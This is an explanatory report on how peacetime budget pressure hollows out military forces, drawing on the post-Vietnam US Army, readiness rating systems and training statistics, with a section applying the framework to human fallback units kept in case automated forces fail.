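# Peacetime budget pressure and the loss of rarely used military capabilities

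## What a hollow force is and how capacity is paid for in peacetime

Armed forces spend part of every annual budget on capabilities they hope never to use. They pay reservists, store ammunition, fly practice sorties and maintain older equipment in case the newer kind fails. In quiet years this spending produces little that outsiders can see, which raises the question of whether idle capacity loses its funding first when a government needs to save money. The same question would matter if AI systems came to do most of the work of soldiers and police. A state might then keep units of people in reserve in case those systems failed, and those units would sit idle for years at a time.

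The result of such cuts is usually called a *hollow force*. The US Congressional Research Service's *A Historical Perspective on “Hollow Forces”* (2012) applies the term to forces that appear ready for their missions but, on examination, lack people, equipment, maintenance or training. General Edward Meyer, then head of the US Army, made the phrase famous in 1980 when he told Congress that he had a "hollow Army". Hollowness is a gap between the forces planners believe they have and the forces that would turn up, so a small army with full units is not hollow, and neither is a reserve brigade that everyone knows would need three months to prepare.

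People also use the phrase "hollow force" to lobby. The Congressional Research Service notes the complaint that officials use it to cut off debate about priorities. It also judged that the phrase mostly did not fit the US force of the 1990s, which many people called hollow at the time.

### The parts of a defence budget

Four accounts make up nearly all of a modern defence budget. Military personnel money covers pay and allowances, retirement and health contributions, bonuses and the cost of moving people between posts, according to the White House's *Department of War* (2026), the defence chapter of the 2027 US budget. Operation and maintenance money pays for training, fuel, spare parts and repairs. Procurement money buys weapons, vehicles and munitions, and research money pays for designing and testing their successors.

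Cuts to different accounts save money at different speeds. Congress grants a sum, and the Department of Defense spends it over months or years, because a shipyard, for example, collects payments as work proceeds. Cancelling a ship therefore does little to reduce this year's deficit. The department's *FY25 Green Book*, an annual volume of budget tables, gives the rates at which changes in funding become changes in spending.

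| Account | Request for 2025 | Saved in the first year per $100 cut |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | $182 billion | $80 (Army) |
| Operation and maintenance | $338 billion | $35 (Army) |
| Procurement | $168 billion | $6 (Army ammunition), $3.50 (Navy shipbuilding) |
| Research | $143 billion | $38 (Army) |

By the end of the second year, the Army's operation and maintenance cut has saved $83 and the ammunition cut has saved $41. These rates leave out pay and fuel, which the department spends quickly, so they understate how fast a cut to the whole operation and maintenance account lowers spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Spending* estimated that a $6 billion funding cut from freezing that account would lower spending by $4 billion in the first year.

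Cutting personnel would save money fastest, but a service can only save on pay by having fewer people, and those people, their families and the towns around their bases notice at once. Operation and maintenance money is easier to cut. It is the largest account, and commanders have some freedom to move it between uses during the year. The part they can move is smaller than the total suggests, since about $40 billion of the 2025 request was for the military health system. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Defense Department Off the Hamster Wheel*, which drew on a consultancy's analysis of budget documents, considered three places to cut the account: overhead, the size of the force, and readiness and the pace of operations. Years of trimming had left little to save in overhead, and the article identified readiness and pace as the likely source of the largest savings.

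In the spring of 2026, the US Army was $4 billion to $6 billion short with months of the financial year still to run, and it cut training. *Army cuts training as service is short billions of dollars* (Beynon, 2026) reported that the Army had cancelled a combat engineering course and an artillery course, and that one corps of some 70,000 soldiers stood to lose about half its budget and have its pilots' flying reduced to the mandatory minimum. According to an internal plan, the corps' aviation units would deploy the next year at lower readiness, and units would need a full year to rebuild their proficiency, although the cuts saved money within weeks. Nothing had visibly closed, and the public learned of the damage because a reporter saw internal documents.

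Much of the cost came from the war with Iran and the mission on the southern border, and the White House was asking Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, 44 percent more than the year before, so this was hardly peacetime neglect. A shortage within a single year can hurt training even while the overall budget grows. Stassis (2026) reported in *House committee advances spending bill with cuts to Air Force flying hours* that a House committee approved a spending bill in June that cut the Air Force's flying hours and raised other items.

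When money stays short for several years, procurement becomes the better place to cut, because its slower savings have time to take effect. The Congressional Research Service found that from the 1950s through the 1990s, US procurement fell more steeply than the total budget when budgets shrank and rose more steeply when they grew. In the 1990s the Pentagon protected training by adding money to operation and maintenance each year, while it held procurement just under $45 billion from 1994 to 1998, a period that became known as the "procurement holiday".

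Idle capacity therefore has no single budget line. Flying hours are funded from operation and maintenance, missile stockpiles from procurement, and reservists' pay from personnel, and each account faces different pressures. Some cuts involve no choice among these accounts. When automatic cuts took effect in the US in 2013, the Pentagon took money from its accounts roughly in proportion to their size, so operation and maintenance lost the most, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

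### Ready for what, for when, with what

How much this matters depends on what the force is supposed to be ready to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Readiness* points out that the word *readiness*, used broadly, covers almost every aspect of a military. A term that broad can be used to justify nearly any request for funds. More narrowly, readiness means how well and how soon a force can do a stated task.

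That way of thinking owes most to the political scientist Richard Betts, whose *Military Readiness* (1995) separated three meanings of "readiness". Operational readiness is the ability of existing units to fight immediately. Structural readiness is the number of organized units that could fight after some time to prepare. Mobilization readiness is the plans and arrangements that would shorten the time a country needs to rebuild a large military it has let go. The main difficulty is that operational and structural readiness are both vital and compete for the same money.

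Betts also gave a test of readiness, which Admiral John Harvey, a former head of the US Navy's Fleet Forces Command, laid out in War on the Rocks' *Get Real on Military Readiness*. A country is ready if it has enough time, between deciding to start preparing and the start of the fighting, to turn its potential capability into the actual capability that the conflict demands. The same force, if it needs sixty days to prepare, is ready for a war that gives ninety days' notice but not for one that gives ten.

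Officers still take three questions from Betts: ready for what, ready for when, and ready with what? The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness*, by the US Army strategist Daniel Sukman, links the second question to the split between active and reserve forces. Units that would deploy late in a war can sit in the reserves, where they cost less, provided planners have guessed the warning time correctly. The third question concerns which units and equipment must meet the deadline, and asking it exposes dependencies that are easy to forget. Sukman's example is an armoured brigade at the top level of training that cannot leave for 90 days because there are no ships or aircraft to carry it.

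Operational readiness also wears out, so a government has to pay for it again every year. A big exercise improves a brigade's soldiers but wears down its vehicles. Keeping a unit permanently able to leave within days uses a lot of fuel and spare parts, and Galvin (2023), in *‘Just in Case’ versus ‘Just in Time’*, a US Army War College paper, repeats Betts's warning that this becomes wasteful when war is unlikely.

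### Money for eight units, spread over ten

A hypothetical example shows how a force can go hollow without anyone deciding it should. An army has ten units and an annual budget of 800. Each unit costs 100 a year to fund fully: 20 for its headquarters, barracks and base, 50 for its people, and 30 for training, fuel and repairs. The army could disband two units and fully fund the other eight, but it keeps all ten.

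The ten headquarters and bases have a fixed cost of 200, which leaves 600 for people, training, fuel and repairs, compared with 640 if there were only eight units. If the army keeps each unit at nine-tenths of its people, they cost 450. The remaining 150 gives each unit 15 for training, fuel and repairs, half of what it needs.

| | Eight units | Ten units |
|---|---|---|
| Units on the organization chart | 8 | 10 |
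| Spending on people | 400 | 450 |
| Spending on training, fuel and repairs | 240 | 150 |
| People in each unit, share of need | 100% | 90% |
| Training, fuel and repairs in each unit, share of need | 100% | 50% |
| Units with all they need to fight now | 8 | 0 |

Each of the ten units is missing one person in ten, and some of those will be mechanics or gunners whose jobs nobody else can do. Vehicles lack parts. The companies may still train on their own, but the exercises in which a whole brigade learns to work together cost the most. Sukman notes that a brigade can be unready even when all its companies are trained, because it may never have practised as a brigade.

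The ten-unit army nevertheless looks bigger to legislators, allies and rivals, who can count its units and people. It has a quarter more units and an eighth more people. Training is harder to measure, though the US Army rates each unit from 1 (best) to 4 on its personnel, the equipment it holds, the condition of that equipment, and its training. Galvin explains that the overall rating usually follows the worst of the four, so an honest report would reveal the ten units' weaknesses. But a unit with 90 percent of its people gets the same top personnel mark as a full one, while a unit with 89 percent gets a lower mark, which Betts thought odd. Commanders have also had some room to adjust the overall rating by judgement, and Galvin warns that a culture that tolerates no defects encourages them to misreport.

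Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, had this mechanism in mind when he attacked "salami-slicing", or meeting a budget target by cutting everything by a percentage. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as calling it the simplest and most politically expedient approach, which keeps the force structure on paper while training, maintenance and manpower decline. It also points out that the Army of the late 1970s could instead have kept fewer divisions at full strength.

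Keeping ten units is not always a mistake, though. Betts asked whether a force at full efficiency in two days is really readier than a larger one that needs two months to be brought up to strength. Galvin considers an army with fifteen brigades, of which the war plans need ten. The Army can keep those ten fully ready and leave five at a lower level, or it can let the ten slip to 80 percent, with 30 days to deploy, and spend the difference on modernizing the other five. He says the choice depends on how likely a war is and how soon it might come, and that preparation times are very hard to compress once a crisis starts. In the invented army, ten thin units beat eight full ones if the country can count on a year's warning and on the money to fill them when the warning comes. This is structural readiness if the generals say openly that the units depend on that warning and money, but the force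 is hollow if they list the same units as available next week.

### Human fallback units

The same framework applies to *human fallback units*, which hardly exist yet. States apply or threaten force through combat, guarding, arrest and crowd control, which this report calls *coercive functions*. A human fallback unit is a group of people kept to take over these functions if an automated force fails. Money is moving towards automation. The Congressional Budget Office describes a $350 billion item in the president's latest budget request as meant mainly for the defence industrial base and next-generation technology, particularly drones and AI infrastructure.

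The best reason to keep people rather than just add more machines is *common-mode failure*, in which one fault disables many systems at once because they share a design, software or a supplier. Suppose a city has ten automated guard systems, and each breaks down one day in a hundred, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are down on the same day is 1 in 10^20, which is effectively zero. But if all ten run the same software, and a bad update or an intruder disables that software one day in ten thousand, all ten will be down together about once every 27 years. Buying ten more copies would not reduce this risk, because the same fault would disable them too.

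People tire, panic and sometimes disobey, but a software update does not make them all do so at once. A human police reserve protects against a failure of the automated force only to the extent that the two are separate. If the reserve depends on the automated force's radios, dispatch system or vehicles, it will fail too.

Betts's questions show how demanding this role is. The task might be to guard a prison, make arrests or hold a border post. The equipment has to be independent of whatever has failed. Timing is the hard part, because a software fault gives no warning. An army facing a slow-building foreign threat can justify understaffed units by arguing that it will have months to fill them. That argument doesn't work for a fallback unit that has to take over a prison tonight, at least for the first days of an outage. The unit needs operational readiness, the kind of readiness that a government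 has to pay for again every year and can cut with the least immediate objection.

When money runs short, a government can abolish a unit of this kind, which saves the whole cost and lets planners know that the capability is gone. It can pay in full to keep the unit's people practised and its equipment repaired. Or it can keep the unit on paper and empty it, as the invented army did with its ten. This saves only part of the money, since the headquarters and barracks cost as much as before, and it leaves planners relying on a unit that may not be available when they need it. An emptied unit does have some value. It keeps a nucleus of officers, a legal basis and a place to put recruits, and a government that later has time and money can rebuild from those faster than from nothing. But an emptied unit is hard to tell from a working one from outside, because both have a commander, a budget line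 and an address. The surest way to check is to call the unit out without notice.

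## The historical record of the US Army after Vietnam

The US Army of the 1970s is the standard example of a hollow force, and most later warnings about hollowness refer back to it. The defence budget cuts that politicians made after Vietnam cannot fully explain the Army's decay, although they are the usual explanation. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that defence spending, adjusted for inflation, fell by 31 percent between 1969 and 1975. Spending began to rise slowly in 1976, however, and had grown for four years by the time General Meyer told Congress about the Army's condition in 1980. People who have studied the episode still disagree about how much to blame the Army's own choices and the end of the draft.

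### Sixteen divisions from the same number of soldiers

The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and by the end of that year Army leaders thought they could sustain a force of about 785,000 with volunteers. The Army had 13 active divisions of roughly 16,000 soldiers each. In March 1974 the chief of staff, General Creighton Abrams, told a House subcommittee that he wanted 16 divisions, but he did not ask for more soldiers.

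| | Active divisions | Soldiers in the Army | Soldiers per division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964, before the Vietnam build-up | 16 | 969,000 | 61,000 |
| Early 1974 | 13 | 785,000 | 60,000 |
| The plan for 1976 | 16 | 785,000 | 49,000 |

The last column divides the whole Army among its divisions, so it includes the supply troops, instructors and headquarters staff behind each one. General Abrams planned to find people for the new divisions by converting about 26,000 of these support posts into combat posts. In a war, the reserves would provide much of the support that the active Army had given up.

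Abrams (1975) reconstructed the decision a year later in *The Sixteen Division Force*. Abrams, a major at the Army's staff college who shared General Abrams's name, had interviewed Defence Secretary James Schlesinger and had a letter from the general's successor. The motive was partly military. The Soviet army had grown and modernized while the United States was fighting in Vietnam, and General Abrams told Congress that his force had only a marginal chance of carrying out national strategy without nuclear weapons.

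Another aim was to protect the Army's manpower and funding. Congress had been cutting the Army's strength and thought too many soldiers worked in support. Schlesinger promised the Army a floor of 785,000 soldiers and let it use any posts it saved for combat units, so it could add combat units by trimming its headquarters. Some officers preferred a plan for 11 divisions with more equipment and fuller support. Schlesinger believed Congress would have used such a plan to cut the Army to perhaps 690,000 without spending more on equipment.

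The hypothetical army in the previous section kept ten units when it could afford eight, and General Abrams's reasoning explains why a capable officer might do that. Legislators valued divisions and regarded supply posts as waste, so soldiers in divisions were harder to cut. The approach worked, at least at first, and Congress left the Army's strength alone in the 1975 budget for the first time in five years.

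In August 1974 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Sam Nunn that removed 18,000 support troops from Europe and let the Pentagon replace them with combat troops. Two captains at the staff college, Wesley Clark and James Golden, argued that the amendment rushed the conversion so much that readiness would drop appreciably across all 24 active and reserve divisions. The Army's leaders knew that readiness would suffer for a while, but they supported the amendment because it headed off a rival proposal to bring troops home from Europe, after which those units would probably have been cut next.

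Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, reported in *How the Army Planned for Three New Divisions* (1977) that the Army had never drawn up an overall plan for adding the divisions. Some units activated a year and a half earlier still lacked the mix of people and equipment they needed to train. Two of the three divisions started out as ordinary infantry because the Army did not have enough tanks and other equipment to mechanize them. The divisions also depended on reserve brigades to complete them, and Staats doubted that those brigades could mobilize, deploy and fight alongside the active ones.

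The Army was particularly short of sergeants for the new divisions, and it did not begin retraining sergeants for combat jobs until January 1976, about eighteen months after it had activated the first units. It expected to take sergeants from its other divisions to make the new ones ready by the dates it had promised Congress. Taking them would spread the shortage to units that had been sound. The Army replied that it had known about the risks and had worked to limit the disruption.

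### Full units in Europe, empty companies at home

According to *A "Hollow Army" Reappraised* (Jones, 2012), General Bernard Rogers, who led the Army before Meyer, raised units in Europe above their authorized strength, knowing that this would leave units in the United States short of soldiers.

The Army's shortage of soldiers came to public notice on 29 May 1980, at a hearing of a House Armed Services subcommittee. Sonny Montgomery, a congressman from Mississippi and a general in its National Guard, had just visited Fort Hood in Texas, where he found that tank companies had 12 tanks each instead of 17. General Edward Meyer, the Army chief of staff, confirmed this and added, "Right now, as I have said before, we have a hollow Army." He said that the forces in Europe, Panama and Korea were at full strength, but combat units in the United States were some 17,000 soldiers short. Anywhere in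 the country except the 82nd Airborne Division, a visitor would find "companies and platoons which have been zeroed out", meaning that they were still on the organization chart but had no soldiers.

A small national shortage could seriously damage the units with the lowest priority for soldiers. The gap of 17,000 was only about 2 percent of 785,000, and most units would hardly have noticed it if the Army had spread it evenly. But if the whole gap fell on the nine US-based divisions other than the 82nd, each would lack about 1,900 soldiers, or 12 percent of its people, and a division that concentrated its losses would have to empty several companies completely.

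By 1979, the Congressional Research Service reports, the Army rated six of its ten US-based divisions "not combat-ready". It gave the same rating to one of its four divisions in Europe. The reserves were in a worse state than the active units at home. They had the same shortages of people, often used worn equipment handed down from active units, and had too little time to train for their tasks under the war plans. These weaknesses had become more dangerous since the reorganization, because the active Army could no longer go to a major war without calling up reserve support units.

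NATO's war plan depended on these depleted units. It called for the forces in Europe to hold a defensive line until reinforcements arrived from the United States to counterattack. In a closed hearing in 1978, Meyer, then the Army's head of operations, said that with four to eight days' warning the Army could have 12 or 13 divisions in Europe after 30 days of war. Four were already there, and most of the other eight or nine would have had to come from the ten in the United States. A year later, the Army rated only four of those ten as ready.

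Rogers's choice was defensible in any single year. A half-empty battalion in Germany would have had days at most to fill its ranks before fighting the Soviet army, while one in Texas would have had a few weeks. The forward units also visibly reassured allies. But the same argument applied every year, so the Army kept taking people from the units at home. A human unit kept as a fallback would be in a similar position if an automated force did the daily work.

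### Pay and recruits

The Army was short of people largely because it had come to pay poorly. Basic pay rose by 61 percent, before inflation, between 1969 and 1973, as the Pentagon prepared to end the draft. It then fell behind prices, and by 1980 it was worth almost 20 percent less than in 1972. The early raises had gone mostly to new recruits, so experienced sergeants earned only about 30 percent more than a newcomer. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 1979 a junior soldier with a small family could fall below the official poverty line. Army grocery stores took in almost $10 million in food stamps that year.

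The government also cut spending on recruiting. The Ford administration's 1977 budget reduced enlistment bonuses from $72 million to $29 million and cut advertising, because officials thought recruiters had enough money or even too much. Congress ended the Vietnam-era GI Bill, which had helped veterans pay for college. The Army finished the 1978 budget year only 3,062 soldiers below its authorized strength, but a year later it was 15,444 below, according to Jones.

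Recruiters lowered their standards to fill the gap, and the Army's recruiting command faced accusations of cheating. Only half of the 1980 recruits had finished high school. The Army had to discharge about 40 percent of its late-1970s recruits for indiscipline or unsuitability before their first term ended. Peyer (1994), in *Hollow Force*, adds that re-enlistment fell 11 percent below target, so the Army lost the people it most needed to train the newcomers. Maintenance suffered too, and units took parts from some vehicles to keep others running.

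### The dispute over causes

The Congressional Research Service found that after Vietnam, operation and maintenance funding relative to the size of the force kept growing at a steady rate, even after adjusting for inflation. This is good evidence against the claim that Congress left the Army without enough money for training, fuel and spare parts, but it is not decisive. The Pentagon changed what it counted in this account so often that building a consistent series requires reworking the data in detail. The figures also cover all the services, so the Army could still have had a shortage. And military running costs tend to rise faster than prices in general, so an army might need steady growth just to train as much as it did the year before.

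Jones, a professor at the Army War College and a former Pentagon official, makes the fullest case against the usual account. He notes that the Ford administration created three divisions without asking for the people to fill them, and that Congress did not offer any. The end of the draft left the Army competing with employers and colleges for a shrinking number of young men. President Jimmy Carter, whom later critics blamed for the hollow Army, raised defence spending by 3.1 percent in real terms in fiscal 1980 and asked for 5.4 percent more in 1981. Congress had cut his first three requests by $6 billion in total. Jones also doubts that more money for weapons would have helped much, because the new tank and infantry fighting vehicle still had technical problems and factories could not have built them much faster.

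The arithmetic supports Jones on the divisions. The three added divisions, at 16,000 soldiers each, needed 48,000, almost three times the shortage that Meyer reported. If the Army had stayed at 13 divisions, it could have filled every company, provided that Congress let it keep the soldiers, but General Abrams had doubted that Congress would.

Jones also argues that the hearing was election-year politics. Samuel Stratton, the subcommittee's chairman, was a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets. A House committee had recommended $5.1 billion more than Carter wanted, and Carter and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had written to ask the Senate to remove many of the additions. Stratton called in the service chiefs to find out whether they agreed with Carter. The members did not ask Meyer for evidence or ask him what the empty companies meant for the defence of Europe. The next day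 the *Washington Post* reported on its front page that the chiefs had broken with the president.

Officers and members of Congress worked together against Carter's budgets. *Conflict, Cooperation, and Congressional End-Runs* (Mini 2007) describes how officers leaked to the press and lobbied Congress from the start of Carter's term. The dispute led Carter to veto the 1979 defence spending bill. In 1980, newspapers ran a series of alarming stories, including one about a Navy supply ship that could not deploy because it lacked experienced engine-room staff and another about a fighter wing with only 23 of its 66 aircraft fit for their mission. Jones cites the Congressional Budget Office's 1994 conclusion that much of what people knew about the hollow force was anecdotal, that the press had sensationalized the problem, and that some officers may have publicized it on purpose.

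Meyer's statements are not entirely consistent. In the closed hearing of 1978, he said that the reinforcements needed in the first 30 days were in reasonably good condition. In a 1988 interview, he recalled telling Carter at Camp David in November 1979 that the Army had enough people for only four of its 12 divisions, although it then had 16 active divisions. Carter wrote in his diary entry for that day that the chiefs were generally pleased. The journalist James Kitfield later wrote that Meyer had told Carter that only four of the ten US-based divisions could deploy. This means that six of the ten were not ready, so Kitfield's figure and the famous rating may have the same origin.

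In January 1979 Meyer told students at the staff college that the Army had recently introduced a stricter reporting system, and that most active units had dropped by one grade as a result. This is a good reason not to treat the poor ratings of 1979 as a sudden collapse, but a weaker reason to think they were wrong, because the Army had replaced the old system after officers stopped believing its high grades. The new system also had faults. In June 1980 GAO found that nearly 400 units were still using outdated models to calculate what people and equipment they needed, so some were measuring themselves against the wrong requirements.

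Meyer's defenders can point to a similar finding by auditors three years before the hearing. In *Another Look at the Readiness of Strategic Army Forces* (1977), GAO doubted that the units kept in the United States for emergencies could deploy quickly and fully ready for combat. Units had reported their essential equipment in good order when much of it needed a lot of work, and a shortage of funds was limiting maintenance and training. GAO was not asking for a larger Army budget, and it published the report in Carter's first year, so election-year politics cannot explain its findings. Jones's own research also found some evidence that money mattered. Congress substantially cut operation and maintenance in the 1980 budget, and a House subcommittee had long regarded that account as full of waste.

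Other evidence on the defenders' side is weaker. The Heritage Foundation's *Shortchanging Military Readiness* (1983) reported that under 40 percent of Army divisions, Air Force squadrons and Navy ships were fully or substantially ready in 1980, but Jones could find no source for the figure. *Preventing a Hollow Army* (Diven, 2012) tested the post-Vietnam Army against seven causes of hollowness listed in an earlier study, including low public support, falling pay and neglected maintenance, and concluded that the Army had been hollow. Most of the seven got worse in the same years, so this test can confirm that the Army was in trouble but cannot show which causes mattered most.

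Pay largely reconciles the two accounts. By letting wages fall almost 20 percent behind prices, the government cut its personnel budget, even though it never announced a cut and the total defence budget rose. Jones is right that Carter's budgets grew, but the growth favoured equipment. Between 1976 and 1981, funding for procurement and research rose by 43 percent after inflation, while operation and maintenance rose by 30 percent. Low pay and small recruiting budgets made soldiers scarce. The three extra divisions then spread those soldiers more thinly, and Rogers's decision determined which units were left short of them.

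### The recovery of the 1980s

Recruiting improved soon after Congress raised military pay, which is consistent with low pay having been a large part of the problem. Congress raised pay by 11.7 percent one year and 14.3 percent the next, and later brought back money for college. General Maxwell Thurman, whom Meyer had put in charge of recruiting, also rebuilt the recruiting system with the help of professional advertisers. The military sorts recruits by an aptitude test, and the share in the lowest category it would accept fell from 31 percent in 1980 to 8 percent in 1983. Fernandez (1987), an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, called the improvement in recruiting striking. In November 1983 the defence secretary declared that the all-volunteer force was no longer an experiment.

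Pay explains only part of the Army's recovery. A deep recession in 1981 and 1982 made civilian jobs scarce, which made recruiting easier. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 1985 that the whole defence budget was growing faster than in any comparable peacetime period since the Second World War. Critics were already complaining about how much of the money went to waste and inflated prices. The Army also changed its training and its doctrine for fighting in Europe, and it relied less on stripping some units to fill others. Because these changes happened together, nobody can measure how much each one contributed.

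The timing still gives some evidence about the cause. By 1985 most measures of military performance had improved only modestly, but recruit quality was one of the few exceptions. Higher spending therefore eased the personnel problem faster than most others. The number of combat units also did not shrink in these years, which limits Jones's argument about the extra divisions. Sixteen divisions were too many for the pay and recruits of 1979, but the Army could fill them once the government was willing to pay for them.

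An army can recruit privates within months, but it takes years to turn them into experienced sergeants. General Peter Chiarelli, the Army's second-ranking officer, told Congress in 2011 that rebuilding after Vietnam had taken 10 to 12 years. By that estimate, the rebuilding took about as long as the decline, and the Army was fortunate that no major war came in the meantime. US forces won the 1991 Gulf War quickly, but Senator John McCain argued that they had needed the months Saddam Hussein gave them to prepare, partly because of serious problems in calling up and training the reserves.

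Not everyone accepts that the Army recovered in the 1980s. Griese (2016), in *Hollow Force, Hollow Metaphor*, recounts that William Darryl Henderson, a retired colonel, supported Meyer's claim in a 1990 book and also called the Army of the 1980s "hollow". Henderson had studied more than a decade of data on recruits and personnel management, as well as unit performance in large exercises, and judged the Army mediocre at best. Either the money had failed to fix how the Army managed its people, or Henderson was using "hollow" to mean something closer to "disappointing".

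### "Hollow" as an argument for money

Peyer notes that Meyer at first used the word "hollow" almost exclusively about numbers of people. It soon came to cover training, weapons, maintenance and spare parts too, until it was as useful in a budget request as the word "readiness".

In 1993 McCain compiled the service chiefs' worries in a report called *Going Hollow*. The Pentagon asked Meyer, by then retired, to lead a task force on readiness, which concluded that readiness was acceptable in most measurable areas but could deteriorate (Defense Science Board, 1994). The Cato Institute cites a Congressional Budget Office report from spring 1994 that found the readiness of deployable units high by historical standards. William Perry, the defence secretary, told a congressional committee that calling US forces hollow was "not only wrong, but dangerous". The Heritage Foundation's *The Truth Is Out*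 replied that a growing number of units lacked proper training and maintenance. By 1998 the chiefs were warning of a new hollow force while asking for more than $125 billion extra over five years (Government Executive, *The myth of the hollow force*, 1998).

The phrase returned when Congress limited defence spending in 2011. That year Leon Panetta, the new defence secretary, promised "no hollow force on my watch". Diven, who believed that the Army of the 1970s had been hollow, concluded that the label did not fit the Army of 2012. Griese read the services' annual statements to Congress from 2013 to 2015 and found that the Army and the Marine Corps used the phrase most, in different senses and no more clearly than Meyer had. He advised military leaders to drop it and describe the actual shortage.

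Public statements are a poor guide to how hollow the Army was, because service chiefs who want money have a reason to exaggerate the problem. Commanders' reports can understate it. The 1977 audit is more useful than either because the auditors looked at the equipment themselves.

### How much weight one case can bear

The case has limits as evidence. People study the Army of the 1970s because it went wrong, and an army that came through similar cuts well would have attracted fewer books. The draft ended, pay lost its value and the number of divisions grew within a few years of one another, so the testimony cannot be used to separate their effects. The reinforcements were also never tested in a European war, and divisions might have fought better or worse than their ratings suggested.

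The evidence is stronger on which units lost their people first, because witnesses who disagree about nearly everything else agree that it was the units at home. Meyer described full units abroad and empty companies at home. Jones thinks Meyer's phrase "hollow Army" misled the country for thirty years, but he describes the same pattern and attributes it to a deliberate decision by Rogers. Auditors had doubts about the home-based units before either man gave his account.

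The units the Army left short of soldiers were those that planners thought they would have time to fill later. Lack of use alone did not lead to neglect. The Army kept its divisions in Germany full, although they spent the whole Cold War waiting for an attack that never came. It also kept the 82nd Airborne full at home in North Carolina, because it expected to send that division first in a crisis.

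## Budget and readiness statistics on training hours

Much of the evidence on the Army of the 1970s is testimony from people who had a budget or a reputation to defend. Training is better documented because the services count it every year and have done so through several periods of tight budgets. It is also a good test of whether budget cuts fall first on idle capacity, since few people outside a base notice when training stops.

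### How the services count training and rate units

The Air Force counts flying hours, the Navy counts steaming days (days a ship spends under way), and the Army counts the miles its tanks drive. The services also track participation in larger events, including how many battalions go to the Army's National Training Center for mock battles and how many units join exercises with other services.

These figures measure activity, not all of which is practice. Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Cuda, an analyst at Air Force headquarters, wrote in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *The Hollow Force That Was* (1994) that flying hours do not guarantee readiness, although good training is impossible without enough of them. The Air Force's total also includes cargo runs and other operational flights, so the total can rise during a war. In fiscal 1991, the year of the Gulf War, the C-5 transport fleet flew 175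 percent more than planned, according to GAO. In the same period, the Air Force sent its AWACS radar aircraft on so many real missions that it had trouble training their crews.

Unit readiness ratings are a second source. A unit at C-1 can carry out its full wartime mission, a unit at C-2 can do most of it, and a unit at C-3 can do major portions. A unit at C-4 needs more people, equipment or training before it can carry out its mission. GAO looked at the ratings of more than 10,000 units and found that the share in the top three grades stayed stable from January 1990 to March 1995. But a unit can drop from C-1 to C-3 without changing that share. In the Marine Corps, the share in the top three grades held steady while the share in the top two fell.

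A low grade can also be deliberate. The Air Force wanted all its units at C-2 or better, but the Army let units that would deploy late in a war fall to C-3, and the Navy concentrated on ships about to deploy. A national average therefore combines units managed under different policies.

Commanders can raise their own unit's overall rating, and GAO found that some Air Force commanders kept theirs above the measured level for five or more consecutive months. Air Force officials defended the practice by saying that a commander knows the unit best. Army officials were less comfortable with it, telling GAO that many commanders saw the ratings as "report cards" on their own performance and that nobody could establish afterwards whether the upgrades had been justified. Two of the four National Guard combat units that GAO examined appeared to have understated how many days of training they would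 need to reach C-1.

Ratings are especially unreliable for comparing decades. Singer (1994), in *Trends in Selected Indicators of Military Readiness*, testimony for the Congressional Budget Office, noted that a smaller share of active Marine units reported C-1 or C-2 than in 1980, although senior officers widely agreed that readiness had improved a great deal since then. He suggested having outside experts judge units' performance. GAO also told the Pentagon in 1994 to track a wider set of indicators, and the Pentagon began to develop one.

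The mission-capable rate, the share of aircraft able to fly their missions on an average day, is a more concrete measure. It depends less on a commander's opinion, but it covers only the aircraft, so a squadron can have a high rate even when its pilots are out of practice.

### The Air Force from 1974 to 1989

Cuda assembled fifteen years of Air Force figures, from the end of the draft to the fall of the Berlin Wall. Total flying hours dropped steeply until 1976 and reached a low of 3.1 million in fiscal 1978. They then rose 13 percent to a peak of 3.5 million in 1985, a modest increase for one of the largest peacetime build-ups in US history. Fighter crews' monthly hours rose by 25 percent from 1980 to 1989, while those of bomber, tanker and transport crews stayed flat. The Air Force had no per-crew figures from before 1980, so Cuda relied on anecdotes and hours per aircraft to argue that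 fighter pilots had flown even less in the late 1970s.

The Air Force made its largest budget cuts in the early and middle 1970s, but its worst problems came in the late 1970s, when its budget was low and steady. The time needed to get spare parts explains some of the delay. Planners generally assume that a part arrives in a warehouse two to three years after it is funded. Spending on parts recovered somewhat after a low in 1974, fell again after 1977, and then climbed to a peak in 1985. With that lag, the cuts that began in fiscal 1978 would have reached the mechanics in 1980 or 1981. Singer reports that only 66 percent of Air Force aircraft were mission capable in 1980.

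An official who cuts spare parts therefore saves money at once, while the shortage may not appear until someone else holds the job. Repairing the damage takes just as long. Cuda also found that the share of aircraft fit to fly improved two to four years after the mechanics' experience did.

The accident rate for fighter and attack aircraft rose sharply in 1978 and 1979 and then declined through the 1980s. Low flying hours may well have contributed to the rise, but the Air Force was also losing experienced people and introducing three new combat aircraft, the F-15, F-16 and A-10. The F-15's engine stalled and its turbine blades cracked. Mechanics took parts from one F-15 to repair another at eight times the Air Force's average rate. More money would have bought more parts, but part of the problem was that planners had no history from which to predict what a new aircraft would need.

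Cuda had an institutional interest in showing that low budgets do harm, and he published in the magazine of an association that promotes the Air Force. His figures are still useful because not all of them support that argument. They show that readiness was worst after the budget had stopped falling.

### The 1990s: fewer weapons, protected training

After the Cold War the Pentagon protected training and took the "procurement holiday" described in the first section. Its spending on new equipment fell to roughly half the 1980s average, according to Brookings' *Shoring Up Military Readiness*. It could buy less because the build-up under President Reagan had left it with large stocks of modern weapons. Experience also mattered, because many of the senior officers of 1994 had commanded companies in the 1970s and dealt with the hollow force themselves, as Singer pointed out.

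For a time the policy worked. In 1993 the Air Force's mission-capable rate reached a record 87 percent. The rate for Navy and Marine Corps aircraft was 71 percent, up from 59 percent in 1980. In 1994 the Pentagon spent about $48,000 on operation and maintenance for each person on active duty, more than at the peak of the 1980s even after adjusting for inflation.

Some training still suffered. Army tanks drove significantly fewer miles than planned in 1993 and 1994. The Navy ran short of money for flying late in fiscal 1994, which its officials blamed on the cost of operations abroad. The number of squadrons in the top two grades for training fell by 15 percent in three months. The Navy had more money from the start of the next fiscal year, but GAO found that the squadrons had still not recovered by the following March, partly because the Navy had given some of them more aircraft without enough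 people.

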